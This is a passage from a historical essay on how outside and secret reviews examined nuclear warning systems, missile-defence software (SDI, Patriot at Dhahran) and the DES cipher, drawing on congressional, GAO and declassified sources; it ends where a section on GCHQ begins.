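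The next alarms had a different cause, a faulty communications device. NORAD continuously sent the other command posts a message to check that the lines were working. This message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the numbers of missiles would go. In late May 1980 the device began randomly replacing some of the zeros with 2s, so that 000 could become 002 or 200. Investigators eventually blamed a 46-cent chip.

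The first false display, on May 28, lasted six seconds, and nobody acted on it. At 2:26 a.m. on June 3, the screen at the Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles, and soon after it showed 200. Within two minutes the command had ordered bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. Several minutes later the Pentagon's screen also filled with missiles, but the numbers were different. NORAD's screen stayed clear because its data arrived by another route, and NORAD had no display of what it was sending to everybody else.

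Officers at all the posts soon concluded that the data were false. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no pattern that an attack would produce, and the displays differed from post to post. The Pentagon's duty officer nonetheless called a threat assessment conference, partly to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. As a result, an airborne command post in the Pacific took off. The conference ended 32 minutes after the first false display.

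Odom's calls to Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, probably took place on this night. Odom woke him to report 250 incoming missiles, then called back to say 2,200. Brzezinski was about a minute from telephoning Carter when a third call reported that other warning systems had seen nothing. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates the calls to November 1979. Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, dates them to June 3, 1980, which fits the hour better. The June date might also explain the figure of 2,200, since the machine was turning zeros into 2s.

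NORAD then installed a program change that was supposed to recognize the error. On June 6 it ran the system in the same configuration to reproduce the fault, and the false missile warnings came back. The program change failed to identify them as false in time, and bomber crews started their engines again. In a secret memo, the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Brown told Carter that the change had failed. Hart and Goldwater's public report describes June 6 as part of the search for the cause and does not mention the change.

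Officials had hoped to keep the false alerts quiet. The day after the first one, Brzezinski, in *Missile Warning Incident*, told Carter that the Pentagon's short letter to congressional leaders could double as a press release "if the incident leaks". The Washington Post had the story by June 6. In a secret memo, Brown promised Carter to be "brutally honest internally" while fixing the system with "a minimum of publicity", and admitted that the incidents "weaken further my confidence in the computer system". A week later, Brown (1980), in *False Missile Alerts*, suggested telling the public that there was "no chance" of any irretrievable action on ambiguous computer data. He could hold both views because he trusted the people watching the screens more than the computers, but under his proposal the public would hear mainly the reassurance.

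By June 18 the press was reporting the 46-cent chip, but the public did not learn of the May 28 alarm until 2012. Unredacted's *False Warning of a Nuclear Missile Attack on the United States* (2012) criticized the Pentagon for withholding much of Brown's memo even then. The diagnosis was also less certain than it sounded, because Brown told Carter in July 1980 that NORAD could not get the suspect circuit to fail again. Carter marked that sentence with an exclamation point.

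### What the senators and auditors found

Hart and Goldwater began work in June 1980 at the request of the committee's chairman and issued their report on October 9 in classified and unclassified versions. Hart visited the Pentagon and NORAD, and committee staff visited the Strategic Air Command. The counts Hart and Goldwater published give some idea of how often the system needed human judgment.

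| Period | Routine missile display conferences | Conferences on possible threats to North America |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 |
| January to June 1980 | 2,159 | 69 |

The senators counted only four events in those 18 months that led to a threat assessment conference. Two were the simulation of November 1979 and the chip failure of June 3, 1980. In the other two, sensors detected real objects. In October 1979 a radar in Oregon registered a falling rocket body as a missile launch, and in March 1980 one of four missiles in a Soviet training exercise appeared to be heading for the United States. A public report by auditors later added a fifth conference, on June 6, but Brown's memo records only a lower-level conference that day.

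These figures are hard to compare with earlier ones. In March 1978, Brzezinski (1978) told Carter in *Questions From Your NMCC Visit* that there had been seven false alarms since 1960. Either alarms had since become far more common or, more likely, officials had used a much narrower definition for the earlier count. NORAD's spokesmen could only guess that computer and communications failures produced false data two or three times a year, because NORAD had kept no records of such failures before June 1980. The lack of records may be the senators' most useful finding, since it meant that neither insiders nor outsiders could tell whether the machines were getting worse.

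Hart and Goldwater denied that the June alarms had brought the United States close to nuclear war. They worried more that officers, who had recognized false data well, might have missed a real attack if stray data had arrived just before it. Brown also feared that repeated false alarms would lead somebody to ignore a true one.

By the time the senators reported, NORAD had already made or started most of the technical changes:

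- It gave its own officers a display of the messages going out to other posts.
- It stopped using a blank attack warning to test the lines.
- It added software to confirm that each outgoing message matched the data that went into it. This included a cyclic redundancy check, in which the sender attaches a number calculated from the message and the receiver repeats the calculation to detect changes.
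- It opened a separate test center, at a cost of $16 million, so that engineers no longer had to test software on the live system.

The Strategic Air Command also began requiring its duty officer, under most conditions, to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data before sending crews to their aircraft.

The GAO, Congress's auditing agency, published a second review, *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, in May 1981. It judged that the 1979 and 1980 failures had been preventable and had "nearly caused an international crisis". It also found that the failed chip had caused alerts because the software did not adequately check outgoing messages.

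The GAO's auditors disagreed with the senators about the underlying problem. Hart and Goldwater blamed the rules for buying government computers, which they said made a typical upgrade take five to seven years, and wanted an exemption for the warning system. The GAO compared 427M with a normal purchase and found that the buying phase had taken the usual 34 months. The long delay came afterwards, while contractors and the Air Force were building the system. The auditors blamed a 1970 order to use standard military computers that were not designed for immediate processing, and divided management, with four Air Force offices controlling the contracts of eight companies. Because both reviews were public, readers could see the disagreement and the evidence behind it. The GAO's method was stronger on this point because it compared timelines, while the senators mostly described how cumbersome the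 rules were.

Neither review was fully independent. The senators relied heavily on briefings, and the auditors on NORAD's documents and answers. Contractors and NORAD's own engineers ran the tests that identified the chip. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose work the National Security Archive summarizes, later argued that officials blamed cheap chips and wrong tapes to avoid admitting that their organizations had designed parts of the system badly. He also argued that the same false data could have been much more dangerous during a crisis or a Soviet missile test.

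Publicity did not guarantee repairs either. The GAO had been criticizing 427M since 1978, but by 1981 two of its earlier recommendations, for a reliable power supply and an exemption from using the standard computers, had still not been carried out. In 1985, GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System* reported that the warning system still used incompatible computers and that false events continued. GAO's *Better Management Required to Resolve NORAD Integration Deficiencies* (1989) reported that after almost eight years of work, no phase of five modernization programs was in operation.

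### The Soviet alarm of September 1983

On September 26, 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early warning center near Moscow. A Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, and relations with the United States were very bad. A new satellite system indicated an American missile launch and then four more. Petrov reported a malfunction to the superiors who would have passed on the warning.

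Petrov later explained that a real first strike would have involved far more than five missiles. The satellite system was new and not yet trustworthy, and ground radars did not confirm the launches, but he was still not certain. The usual explanation of the fault is that the satellite registered sunlight reflecting off high clouds as burning rocket motors. Petrov's job was to report, and others would have decided whether to retaliate, so The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) goes too far in crediting the doubting officer with stopping a retaliatory launch. But those making the decision would have had only minutes to question a warning that Petrov had endorsed.

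The public learned of the Soviet alarm in the 1990s, when retired officers began to talk. No Soviet legislator or auditor published anything like the American reports. Still, the evidence that openness repaired the American system and secrecy endangered the Soviet one is thin. Duty officers caught the American alarms and the Soviet one faster than any outside reviewer could have. Soviet engineers reportedly found the cause and changed the system without public pressure. The Soviet satellites were also newer than the American ones, and the two countries had different command procedures and political systems. Soviet records are mostly closed, so outsiders cannot count the Soviet alarms or learn which faults went unrepaired.

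The American test center provides better, though still imperfect, evidence of whether publicity mattered. NORAD had asked for a separate test computer but could not get the money. After the 1979 alarm and the press coverage, officials completed the approvals in under two months instead of the usual 12 to 18. Publicity may have helped, but the alarm alone had frightened the people who controlled the budget. In March 1980, three months before the Senate investigation began, Hartinger already listed the center among the major actions still to be completed. Outside reviewers therefore did not discover this fault or propose its main remedy, but they put the fault on the public record and kept returning to the slower problems of management and power supply that NORAD had not solved.

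### RYaN and the war scare

In 1981 the KGB, the Soviet security service, began another kind of warning system called RYaN, named after the Russian initials for a nuclear missile attack. Officers in foreign capitals looked for signs of preparation for war, such as lights burning late in defense ministries, and a computer model in Moscow compared the strength of the two superpowers. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who secretly worked for Britain, passed on the instructions and later described the program in public. According to Gordievsky, officers sent in alarming reports because Moscow had asked for them, even though they did not believe the reports themselves.

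An error in the KGB's RYaN program was harder to catch than an error in a radar. Operators can check a false missile report against other sensors at once, and within half an hour they know it is wrong because nothing has landed. A forecast that an enemy is preparing a first strike can be wrong for years without being disproved. If Gordievsky was right, the people who collected the evidence for RYaN also had reason to hide their doubts. The KGB had no outside critics, who would probably have been more useful for RYaN than for a missile warning center.

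In November 1983 NATO practiced the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. The Soviet Union responded by putting fighter-bombers loaded with nuclear bombs on 24-hour alert in East Germany, as Jones and Hoffman report in *Newly Released Documents Shed Light on 1983 Nuclear War Scare with Soviets*. Leonard Perroots, an American Air Force general in intelligence, saw signs of the alert and chose not to escalate.

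In 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of cleared reviewers from outside the intelligence agencies, examined the Able Archer war scare for the White House. It concluded that the United States might have inadvertently placed its relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger", and that Soviet leaders had believed Washington was seeking superiority, possibly to strike first. The board could challenge the intelligence agencies in private, but historians could not check its reasoning for 25 years, until the National Security Archive obtained the review in October 2015 after a 12-year effort. Perroots's account came out only in 2021, while the Archive was suing for it, according to the National Security Archive's *Able Archer War Scare "Potentially Disastrous"* (2021). Historians still disagree about how close the two sides came to war.

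## Missile defence software and its critics, 1969 to 1992

The computers behind the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 only had to warn officers, who could check whether the warnings made sense. An anti-missile system has to pick out warheads and hit them within minutes, which leaves people much less to do. Its software must also work in its first real battle. From 1969 onward, computer scientists who had not seen any secret designs argued that nobody could be confident it would.

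### Safeguard

In March 1969 President Richard Nixon proposed Safeguard, a system of radars, computers and nuclear-tipped interceptors to protect American missile silos. Most of the prominent scientists who opposed it were physicists, and they mainly discussed radars, warheads and decoys. A smaller group criticized the software. Daniel McCracken, a writer of programming textbooks, organized Computer Professionals Against the ABM (anti-ballistic missile). J. C. R. Licklider, who had run the Pentagon's computing research program, wrote a skeptical essay for a book about the decision to deploy. Without seeing the design, such critics could point out that big programs usually arrived late and became dependable only after long use, and that nobody could rehearse a nuclear attack.

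Their argument had less influence than the physicists'. In *Arguments that Count*, the historian Rebecca Slayton (2013) traces this to what she calls disciplinary repertoires, the established knowledge and mathematical rules that experts in a field apply to a new problem. In the 1950s the government's leading science advisers already knew that missile defense would need fast computers. But according to Penguin Random House's summary of the book, they had no way to analyze the risks of those computers, so they assessed the radars and missiles, which physics could measure. Software risk became apparent only decades later, once computing had become a science with its own rules.

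Some of the neglect of software has a simpler explanation than secrecy. Richard Garwin, an IBM physicist who also opposed later missile defenses, expected such systems to fail for physical reasons and saw no need for a second objection. "Why should I waste my time on software?" he asked, in a remark repeated in Strategic Studies Quarterly's review of Slayton's book. But better radars or interceptors could answer the physical objection without solving the software problem.

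Safeguard's engineers ran live tests, firing one or two missiles at a time at a test version of the system on Kwajalein, a Pacific atoll. *SDI* (1988), a study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, records that tests of the prototype showed the engineers had prepared the software for the wrong set of faults. Because they had built in a general mechanism for handling faults, they corrected the mistake in a few weeks by changing perhaps 10 percent of the code. This was a good result for the engineers, but it also supported the critics' point, because the mistake came to light only through testing, and a test with two missiles could not expose mistakes that only hundreds would trigger.

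David Parnas (1987) recalled in *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors* that the designers also could not say when an interception would take place over Canada, because the software ignored the border. The Army ran Safeguard's only completed site for a few months in 1975 and 1976, and no enemy ever attacked it.

### Parnas's argument against "Star Wars"

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan asked scientists to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars, was meant to attack Soviet missiles throughout their flight, with weapons in orbit and on the ground. A missile's engines burn for a few minutes. It then releases about ten warheads, possibly mixed with decoys, which coast through space for 20 to 30 minutes. Once a warhead reenters the atmosphere, the defence may have 40 seconds left to hit it. Software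 would have to track all these objects, choose targets, assign weapons and check the results.

Parnas, a computer scientist who had worked on software for Navy aircraft, joined the SDI office's advisory panel on battle-management computing in May 1985. Parnas (1988) later wrote in *SDI* that the panel paid members $1,000 a day. He resigned on June 28 and submitted eight short essays with his letter. He had no general objection to weapons work and based his case on more than 20 years of research in software engineering. The best-known outside critic of SDI software was therefore a defense consultant and, briefly, an insider, but his published argument did not depend on secret information.

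In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985), Parnas explained how software differs from the products of older kinds of engineering. Many physical systems behave continuously, so a small change in the input causes a small change in the output, and an engineer who has tested such a system at several points can infer what it does between them. A program, however, can work correctly for one input and fail completely for the next, and it has far too many possible states to test them all. The Office of Technology Assessment cites the computer scientist John Shore's example of a pocket calculator that adds two eight-digit numbers. If each number can be positive or negative, there are about 40 million billion pairs, and testing them all at one per second would take 1.3 billion years.

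Parnas then listed the features that would make SDI harder to build than other large systems. The most basic was that nobody could know the threat in advance. To tell warheads from decoys, programmers would have to make assumptions about how both behave, and the Soviet Union could change either one on the day of battle. A wrong assumption might leave a subtle but fatal error in the software even if the programmers made no coding mistakes.

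The attacker would also try to destroy the computers and the links between them. Programs can be designed to keep working when some of their equipment fails, but Parnas had seen this succeed only where engineers could predict the likely failures from experience, failures were rare and unrelated, there was spare capacity, and a missed deadline did no lasting harm. None of these conditions would hold during an attack on SDI. The deadlines would be strict, and planners could not work out the worst case because the computing needed would depend on how many objects the enemy launched.

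Nobody could test the whole missile defence system under realistic conditions. Even minor changes to the software of a military aircraft required ground tests and then flights in conditions close to combat, and faults still appeared in battle. Programmers normally repaired those faults on the spot. Parnas described programmers flying to Navy ships by helicopter, and debugging notes on the walls of trucks that had carried computers in Vietnam. In a nuclear war, the battle would be over before anybody could diagnose a fault.

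SDI would also link many separate sensor and weapon systems, each with its own large program that its makers would keep changing. In Parnas's experience, difficulties grew with a system's size and with the number of parts that people could modify independently.

Mathematical proof offered limited help with the lack of tests. The programs Parnas had seen proved correct were well under 500 lines long and performed neatly defined mathematical tasks. Better tools than those of 1985 might have partly eased this limit, but they could not ensure that the specification was right. A proof shows only that a program meets its specification, so a program proved correct would still shoot at the wrong objects if its specification misdescribed Soviet decoys.

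Parnas concluded that nobody could ever have well-founded confidence that the software would work. This is a weaker claim than saying it would certainly fail, and much harder to refute. How much it matters depends on what the system is for. Parnas (1986) argued in *Why We Would Never Trust the SDI Software* that a country that could not trust its missile defense could not give up deterrence, and so could not achieve what Reagan had promised. The SDI office had a more modest aim for early versions, which was to make Soviet planners unsure that an attack would succeed, and a defense of unknown reliability might achieve that.

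### The Eastport reply

The rest of the panel, known as the Eastport Study Group, met for 17 days in the summer of 1985 and reported in December. Its report, *Summer Study 1985* (1985), agreed with Parnas on more points than the public quarrel suggested. The panel wrote that the battle-management software "will contain errors", and did not expect program verification, automatic programming or artificial intelligence to be sufficient. It also rejected the contractors' designs it reviewed. The contractors had chosen sensors and weapons first and treated the software as an addition worth less than five percent of the cost, and the panel thought the resulting programs would be too complex to build or test adequately.

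But the panel concluded that suitable software could be built with the technology of the next several years if the designers chose a different structure for the whole system. It proposed loosely connected "battle groups" of satellites instead of one tightly coordinated network in which every weapon might depend on a shared record of every object. Each group would rely mostly on local data and share information with other groups when it could, while central commanders would keep overall authority. Some weapons would fire at the same target, but the panel estimated that tight coordination improved performance by only about 20 percent.

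This structure was also meant to solve the testing problem. The panel pointed out that the United States had never fired all its nuclear missiles at once, yet trusted them. If a missile has hit its target in 16 of 20 tests, planners can assume roughly the same rate in war, because one missile's malfunction does not usually cause another to malfunction. If battle groups were similarly independent, engineers could test a few of them and estimate how the rest would perform.

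Parnas and a panel member, Charles Seitz, debated the missile defence software at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1985. According to *"Star Wars" Revisited* (Bowyer, 2002), a guide to teaching the debate, Parnas answered that the choice of structure made no difference if nobody could test whether the result met its requirements. When Danny Cohen, the panel's chairman, offered the space shuttle as an example of large software that worked, Parnas replied that NASA could postpone a launch, but the president could not telephone Moscow to postpone a war. Bowyer judges that Seitz argued the system could be built but never really addressed how to test it.

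That seems fair to Seitz's presentation but less fair to the panel's written report, which contained the argument about independent parts. A different weakness of that argument is that copies of a program given the same input fail in the same way at the same moment, which missiles rarely do. If every battle group's software relied on the same wrong assumption about a Soviet decoy, the decoy would fool them all, and tests against American imitations of it would not reveal the mistake. Decentralization would limit failures that spread from one part to another or arise from complicated interactions, but it would do much less about shared mistakes, which were likely because the threat was unknown.

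Others took the panel's side. The Stanford computer scientist John McCarthy, in *Computing for SDI* (1985), objected that no law of computer science ruled out verifying even the most complex programs. He was right, but Parnas's case did not require such a law. The Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* argued, much as Eastport had, for many small computers with separate programs. Defenders also cited the telephone network as an enormous computer system that worked very well. The Office of Technology Assessment answered that the network had become highly dependable only after extensive use and modification.

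The dispute became personal. Parnas wrote that every member of the panel stood to profit if the program continued, and that none had built actual battle-management software. Cohen and Seitz (1986), in *Star Wars Software*, complained that Parnas was responding to his own concerns instead of their report, and that proposing national policy had not been their job. The panel's financial interest was a good reason for outsiders to check its arguments, which they could do because the report was public. Parnas expected to lose his own military contracts for speaking out, and was surprised when he did not.

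### Could secret facts have settled it?

The full Eastport panel discussed only unclassified information, so both sides argued openly about a program with many secrets. It is unclear whether someone with a clearance could have ended the argument.

Detailed intelligence about Soviet missiles would have helped programmers make better assumptions and weakened Parnas's point about the unknown threat, but only until the Soviet Union changed its decoys. No secret file could have weakened his point about testing, because there had never been a nuclear missile attack in which to test the system realistically.

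The panel's case was more vulnerable to classified evidence. Its figure of 20 percent came from assumptions about weapons, sensors and the shape of an attack, and a classified simulation could have shown that loose coordination carried a far larger penalty. Favourable secret results could also have strengthened the case, but they would still have come from simulations, which depend on the same guesses about the enemy as the software does. The panel seems to have understood the value of outside criticism. It recommended several competing simulations, checked where possible by independent and academic groups, and thought the work would gain in quality and credibility if it was not "kept behind walls".

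Secrecy mattered much more for other questions about SDI, such as how far a weapon could reach or whether its satellites would survive an attack. Software critics did not depend on classified facts as physicists did, which may be why software became such an effective subject for people without clearances.

### The 1988 study and its missing chapters

Congress ordered a study of SDI in its funding law for fiscal year 1986 and asked whether the software was feasible. The Office of Technology Assessment delivered a classified version in August 1987. Parnas and Seitz sat on the study's advisory panel, and the SDI office's chief scientist attended as an observer.

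The agency thought there was a significant probability that the system would suffer a "catastrophic failure" the first time it was used in a real war. It defined this, somewhat arbitrarily, as a loss of at least 90 percent of the system's performance. It also thought that questions about the software's dependability might never be resolved, and that software engineering was improving too slowly to change this in the foreseeable future. Existing systems offered no adequate model for building and maintaining such software. SDI officials considered the problems manageable and pointed out that the military had deployed the Minuteman missile and the Navy's Aegis ship defenses without complete system tests.

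These conclusions are close to Parnas's, and the agency reached them in a study that had a classified version. This is modest evidence that secret facts would not have supported the optimists' case. The study does not independently confirm Parnas's view, since he was an adviser and the software chapter quotes him. However, the chapter also quotes the Eastport report, and Seitz had the same chance to object as Parnas.

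Publishing the study took another nine months. The agency complained in the preface that the Defense Department's review moved very slowly or not at all until the SDI office intervened in November 1987. Staff from both organizations revised the text until they agreed that none of it should be classified. The department accepted everything except the last three chapters, which covered ways an enemy could defeat the defenses or attack their satellites. The version published in May 1988 contains only the tables of contents of those chapters and, in the summary, a short account of their conclusions.

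The agency insisted that the missing chapters were general and contained no details useful to an adversary. It argued that withholding them "stifles rational public debate in the United States" and kept nothing from the Soviet Union. Outsiders could not judge this for themselves. They could read, for example, that Soviet nuclear anti-satellite weapons might severely weaken the early versions of the system, and that SDI officials thought they could meet the threat, but the analysis behind the finding was withheld. The software chapter appeared in full, with its evidence, so a skeptical engineer could follow its reasoning. Newspapers, including the Los Angeles Times in *The World* (1988), reported both the anti-satellite and software findings in June.

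Delay could weaken a critical study even when it was published in full. In September 1986, researchers sent the SDI office a critical study of lasers and particle beams for security review, which helped delay its publication until the next year. Computers and People (1987) reported that an SDI spokesman then dismissed the study as a "snapshot in time" and said that the program had made significant progress since.

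The United States never deployed the system Reagan had described, so no battle tested either side's prediction.

### The Patriot failure at Dhahran

The Patriot, a smaller anti-missile system, was used in combat during the Gulf War. On February 25, 1991, an Iraqi Scud missile struck a US Army barracks near Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers. A Patriot battery protecting the area did not fire. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) explains why in unusual detail.

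When a Patriot radar detects something that might be a Scud, the computer uses the object's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where it will appear next. The radar then processes only what it finds inside the range gate, a window around that position. The computer confirms the object as a Scud if it appears there, but if the window is in the wrong place, the system loses the missile and doesn't engage it.

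The computer's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, which the program had to convert into seconds. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimal. Its binary digits, 0.000110011001100..., go on forever, and the computer's registers held only 24 bits. The errors in GAO's figures fit a program that kept 23 binary digits after the point and cut off the rest. The stored value would then be 838,860 divided by 8,388,608, which is about 0.000000095 less than one tenth.

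The clock ticked 3.6 million times in 100 hours. Each tick added an error of 0.0000000954 seconds, which came to about 0.34 seconds in total, and a Scud travels a long way in that time.

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the window (meters) |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

GAO's distances imply a Scud speed of about 2,000 meters per second, but elsewhere GAO gives 3,750 miles per hour (about 1,680 meters per second), which would make the last shift about 575 meters. The difference hardly matters, because the system could not track a Scud after running for about 20 hours, and this battery had run for more than 100.

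The Army knew of the fault two weeks before the strike. On February 11, Israeli data showed that the window had shifted by 20 percent after eight hours. Patriot officials also knew that tracking would fail at 50 percent. Since the shift grew steadily with time, anyone with both figures could have calculated that tracking would fail after 20 hours. GAO found that officials did not use the data for this. They assumed that other crews were not running their systems for eight hours or more at a time.

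Army officials corrected the Patriot software and released the new version on February 16, 1991. On February 21 they warned users that "very long run times" could shift the radar's tracking window, without saying how long that was. A crew could have cleared the error by switching the computer off and on, which took 60 to 90 seconds. GAO says the corrected software reached Dhahran on February 26, the day after the Scud strike there. According to Army documents described in The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991), it reached Saudi Arabia on February 24. Both dates can be right if the tape took two days to reach the base from elsewhere in the country.

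Public disclosure would probably not have saved the soldiers. Outsiders could hardly have found and publicized the fault within two weeks, and there was a reasonable case for keeping it from Iraq during the war. The crews needed to know how long the system could run before a restart, and the officials who could have calculated this never did. An accurate clock would have given the battery a chance to fire but would not have guaranteed a hit.

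An earlier outside review might have noticed the rounding error but thought it harmless. The Army had designed Patriot to move every few hours and to shoot down Soviet aircraft in Europe, which flew at less than half a Scud's speed. The error became deadly when the targets and the way the system was used changed, the kind of surprise Parnas had in mind. Patriot's engineers changed its software six times during the conflict and learned of this error from recordings of the system in use, an advantage SDI would have lacked. Those recordings came only from Israel, because American commanders had declined to attach data recorders, fearing they would shut the system down.

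The public explanation of the Patriot failure improved in stages. In May 1991 the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure* relayed a report that a computer failure had paralyzed the system, but it gave other engineers nothing to learn from. GAO's auditors then read the relevant programs, down to individual machine instructions, and checked the Army's correction by doing the key calculations themselves. A decade earlier, when GAO examined NORAD's missile warning computers, it had relied much more on documents and answers from NORAD. GAO released the Patriot report on February 27, 1992, and sent a free copy to anyone who asked.

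By April, software engineers were discussing the Patriot failure in an online forum for Ada, a programming language used by the military. One message, *Re* (Hefley, 1992), discussed whether the choice of language and hardware had contributed. Readers could also notice a gap in the official explanation, because tracking depends on the time between two radar detections, and if both times carry almost the same error, it should nearly cancel. The numerical analyst Robert Skeel explained why it did not that July, in the newsletter of the Society for Industrial and Applied Mathematics. Programmers had introduced a more accurate time conversion into the Patriot software, but only in some of the places that needed it, so the computer was subtracting a time with one error from a time with a different error.

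## Secret ciphers tested by outsiders, 1973 to 2026

Outsiders have several times examined ciphers that insiders had already reviewed in secret, whereas critics of missile defense software had to argue about programs they had never seen. A cipher is a fixed piece of mathematics, so both groups reviewed the same design, and a working break is hard to dispute. These cases come closest to a controlled comparison of secret and public review, though there are only a handful.

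### The unexplained tables in DES

In May 1973 the National Bureau of Standards, the US agency now called NIST, asked for a cipher that the whole government could use for unclassified data. It got few answers, asked again in August 1974, and this time received a design from IBM. IBM had started work on encryption because a bank wanted to protect its cash machines. *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (Coppersmith, 1994) explains that a thief who tapped the line could copy the message authorizing a payout and resend it until the machine was empty. The Bureau published the design in March 1975, held two public workshops on it in 1976 (NIST, *Data Encryption Standard*), and adopted it in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard, or DES.

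DES enciphers 64-bit blocks with a 56-bit key. It splits each block in half and, in each of 16 rounds, mixes one half with part of the key, scrambles the result and adds it to the other half. The scrambling relies on eight fixed tables called S-boxes, each of which turns six bits into four. Everything else in DES is linear, meaning that each output bit is a simple sum of input bits. If the S-boxes were linear too, anyone with some matching plain and enciphered text could find the key with ordinary algebra.

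The tables were public, but IBM would not explain why it had chosen their entries, and the NSA was known to have advised on the design. Whitfield Diffie, then a young cryptographer at Stanford, had seen the agency's dilemma as early as 1974. It would not want a national standard it could not break, but if it endorsed a weak one and somebody noticed, it would get what Diffie (1998), in *Foreword to Cracking DES*, called "a terrible black eye".

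The subject came up at the second workshop, in September 1976. According to *Report of the Workshop on Cryptography in Support of Computer Security* (Branstad, Gait and Katzke, 1977), IBM's designer confirmed that the S-box entries were not random. The designer said IBM had worked out its criteria independently, but some coincided with classified ones and the team had agreed not to publish them. One participant had studied the S-boxes and found no weakness, but thought their structure might resemble one that could hide a trap door. Most of the others believed IBM's assurance that its choice of entries made the cipher stronger. They also agreed that outsiders could verify the cipher's security more easily if IBM published the criteria.

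The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence then investigated in secret. Its *Unclassified Summary* (1978) concluded that the NSA had indirectly assisted with the S-boxes but "did not tamper with the design of the algorithm in any way". Readers had to take this on trust because the underlying study was classified and the committee said it was in no position to settle scientific arguments.

The explanation came about 12 years later from researchers with no access to the secret. In *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*, Biham and Shamir described a new attack that broke an eight-round version of DES in a few minutes on a personal computer. Full DES has 16 rounds, and the attack broke a 15-round version faster than trying every key.

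Differential cryptanalysis works on pairs of messages, because an attacker who does not know the key soon loses track of a single message as it passes through the rounds. When a machine enciphers two messages under the same key, the key bits change both in the same way and cancel out when the attacker compares them, as the key did when Bletchley's codebreakers added two Tunny intercepts together. This leaves the difference between the messages, and S-boxes turn a given input difference into some output differences more often than others. For one input difference to the first S-box, 8 of the 32 possible input pairs lead to one particular output difference, where an even spread would give two. By chaining likely steps through the rounds, the attacker can predict how some pairs will come out, and the pairs that fit the prediction reveal bits of the key.

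Coppersmith, who had helped design the S-boxes, published the criteria in 1994. IBM had known about the attack by 1974, under the name "T attack", and had built DES to resist it. One rule was that no more than 8 of the 32 pairs could lead to the same output difference, so each S-box on the attacker's path multiplied the odds of success by at most a quarter. Other rules made the differences spread, forcing the attacker through at least 1.6 S-boxes per round on average. Over 12 rounds that makes about 19 S-boxes, which reduces the odds to roughly one in 275 billion. The attack that Biham and Shamir found on the full cipher needed even more data than this suggests, about 160 trillion messages chosen by the attacker and enciphered by the victim's own machine.

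So the tables that had looked suspicious were the strongest part of the design. Coppersmith writes that IBM withheld the criteria after discussions with the NSA because publishing them would have revealed an attack that worked on many ciphers, and the United States would have lost an advantage over other countries. He was on the design team, so he had an interest in this version of events. But the tables had been public since 1975, so anyone could check whether they met the criteria, and other researchers had already worked out several of the criteria. His account is therefore much better evidence than the Senate's assurance.

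Secrecy about differential attacks harmed other people's ciphers. The Japanese telephone company NTT designed its cipher FEAL without protection against them, and researchers used early forms of the method against it in 1988 and 1990. The insiders' knowledge probably had gaps too. In 1993 Mitsuru Matsui of Mitsubishi Electric published a different attack on DES, linear cryptanalysis, which needed only about 9 trillion messages that the attacker did not have to choose. IBM's list contains only one loose rule relevant to this attack.

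### The 56-bit key

The complaint about the key relied only on public information. A 56-bit key has about 72 quadrillion possible values, and an attacker with enough hardware can try them all. A machine with a million chips, each testing a million keys per second, would need 20 hours. Diffie and a Stanford colleague, Martin Hellman, thought an organization with a large budget could build one, and the NSA was the obvious candidate.

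Officials and most of the invited experts thought this far-fetched. The Bureau said its existing computers would take 17,000 years. At the workshops, others accepted the idea of a special machine but argued about its price, its completion date and whether it would keep working long enough to find a key. The published estimates fell steadily over the next two decades.

| Year | Machine | Cost | Time to find a key |
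|---|---|---:|---|
| 1975 | Diffie's first estimate | $650 million | A week |
| 1976 | Workshop estimate for 1990 | $72 million or more | About 20 hours |
| 1977 | Diffie and Hellman's published design | $20 million | A day |
| 1981 | Robert Jueneman's forecast for 1985 | $500,000 | An hour |
| 1993 | Michael Wiener's detailed design | Under $1 million | 3 hours |
| 1998 | Electronic Frontier Foundation's working machine | Under $250,000 | Under 3 days |

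Only the last machine is known to have been built. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built it because the government still maintained that DES was safe, and published the plans so others could copy it. Diffie pointed out that anyone who had recorded old DES messages could now read those too.

Diffie and Hellman had the better argument about DES because they considered the cipher's whole working life. An overwhelming majority of the experts the Senate committee consulted had called DES more than adequate for "at least a 5-10 year time span", and no private attacker is known to have broken it within ten years. But organizations keep a standard for as long as their equipment lasts, and the government was still renewing this one in the 1990s. Careful users could protect themselves by running DES three times with more than one key.

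Secrecy did hide the NSA's preference for a shorter key. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence said only that the agency had "convinced IBM that a reduced key size was sufficient". According to an internal NSA history declassified decades later, the agency had worked with IBM to strengthen the cipher against everything except brute force, and had tried to reduce the key from 64 bits to 48 before settling for 56. The 42 people at the September 1976 workshop had concluded that 48 bits was too short for most purposes. If they had known that the NSA had argued for 48, they would probably have examined 56 more closely.

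NIST held an open international competition for the replacement. From 1997, teams published their designs, explained their choices, and tried to break each other's ciphers. In 2000 NIST chose a cipher by two Belgians, which the NSA later approved for Top Secret information.

### Public-key cryptography at GCHQ

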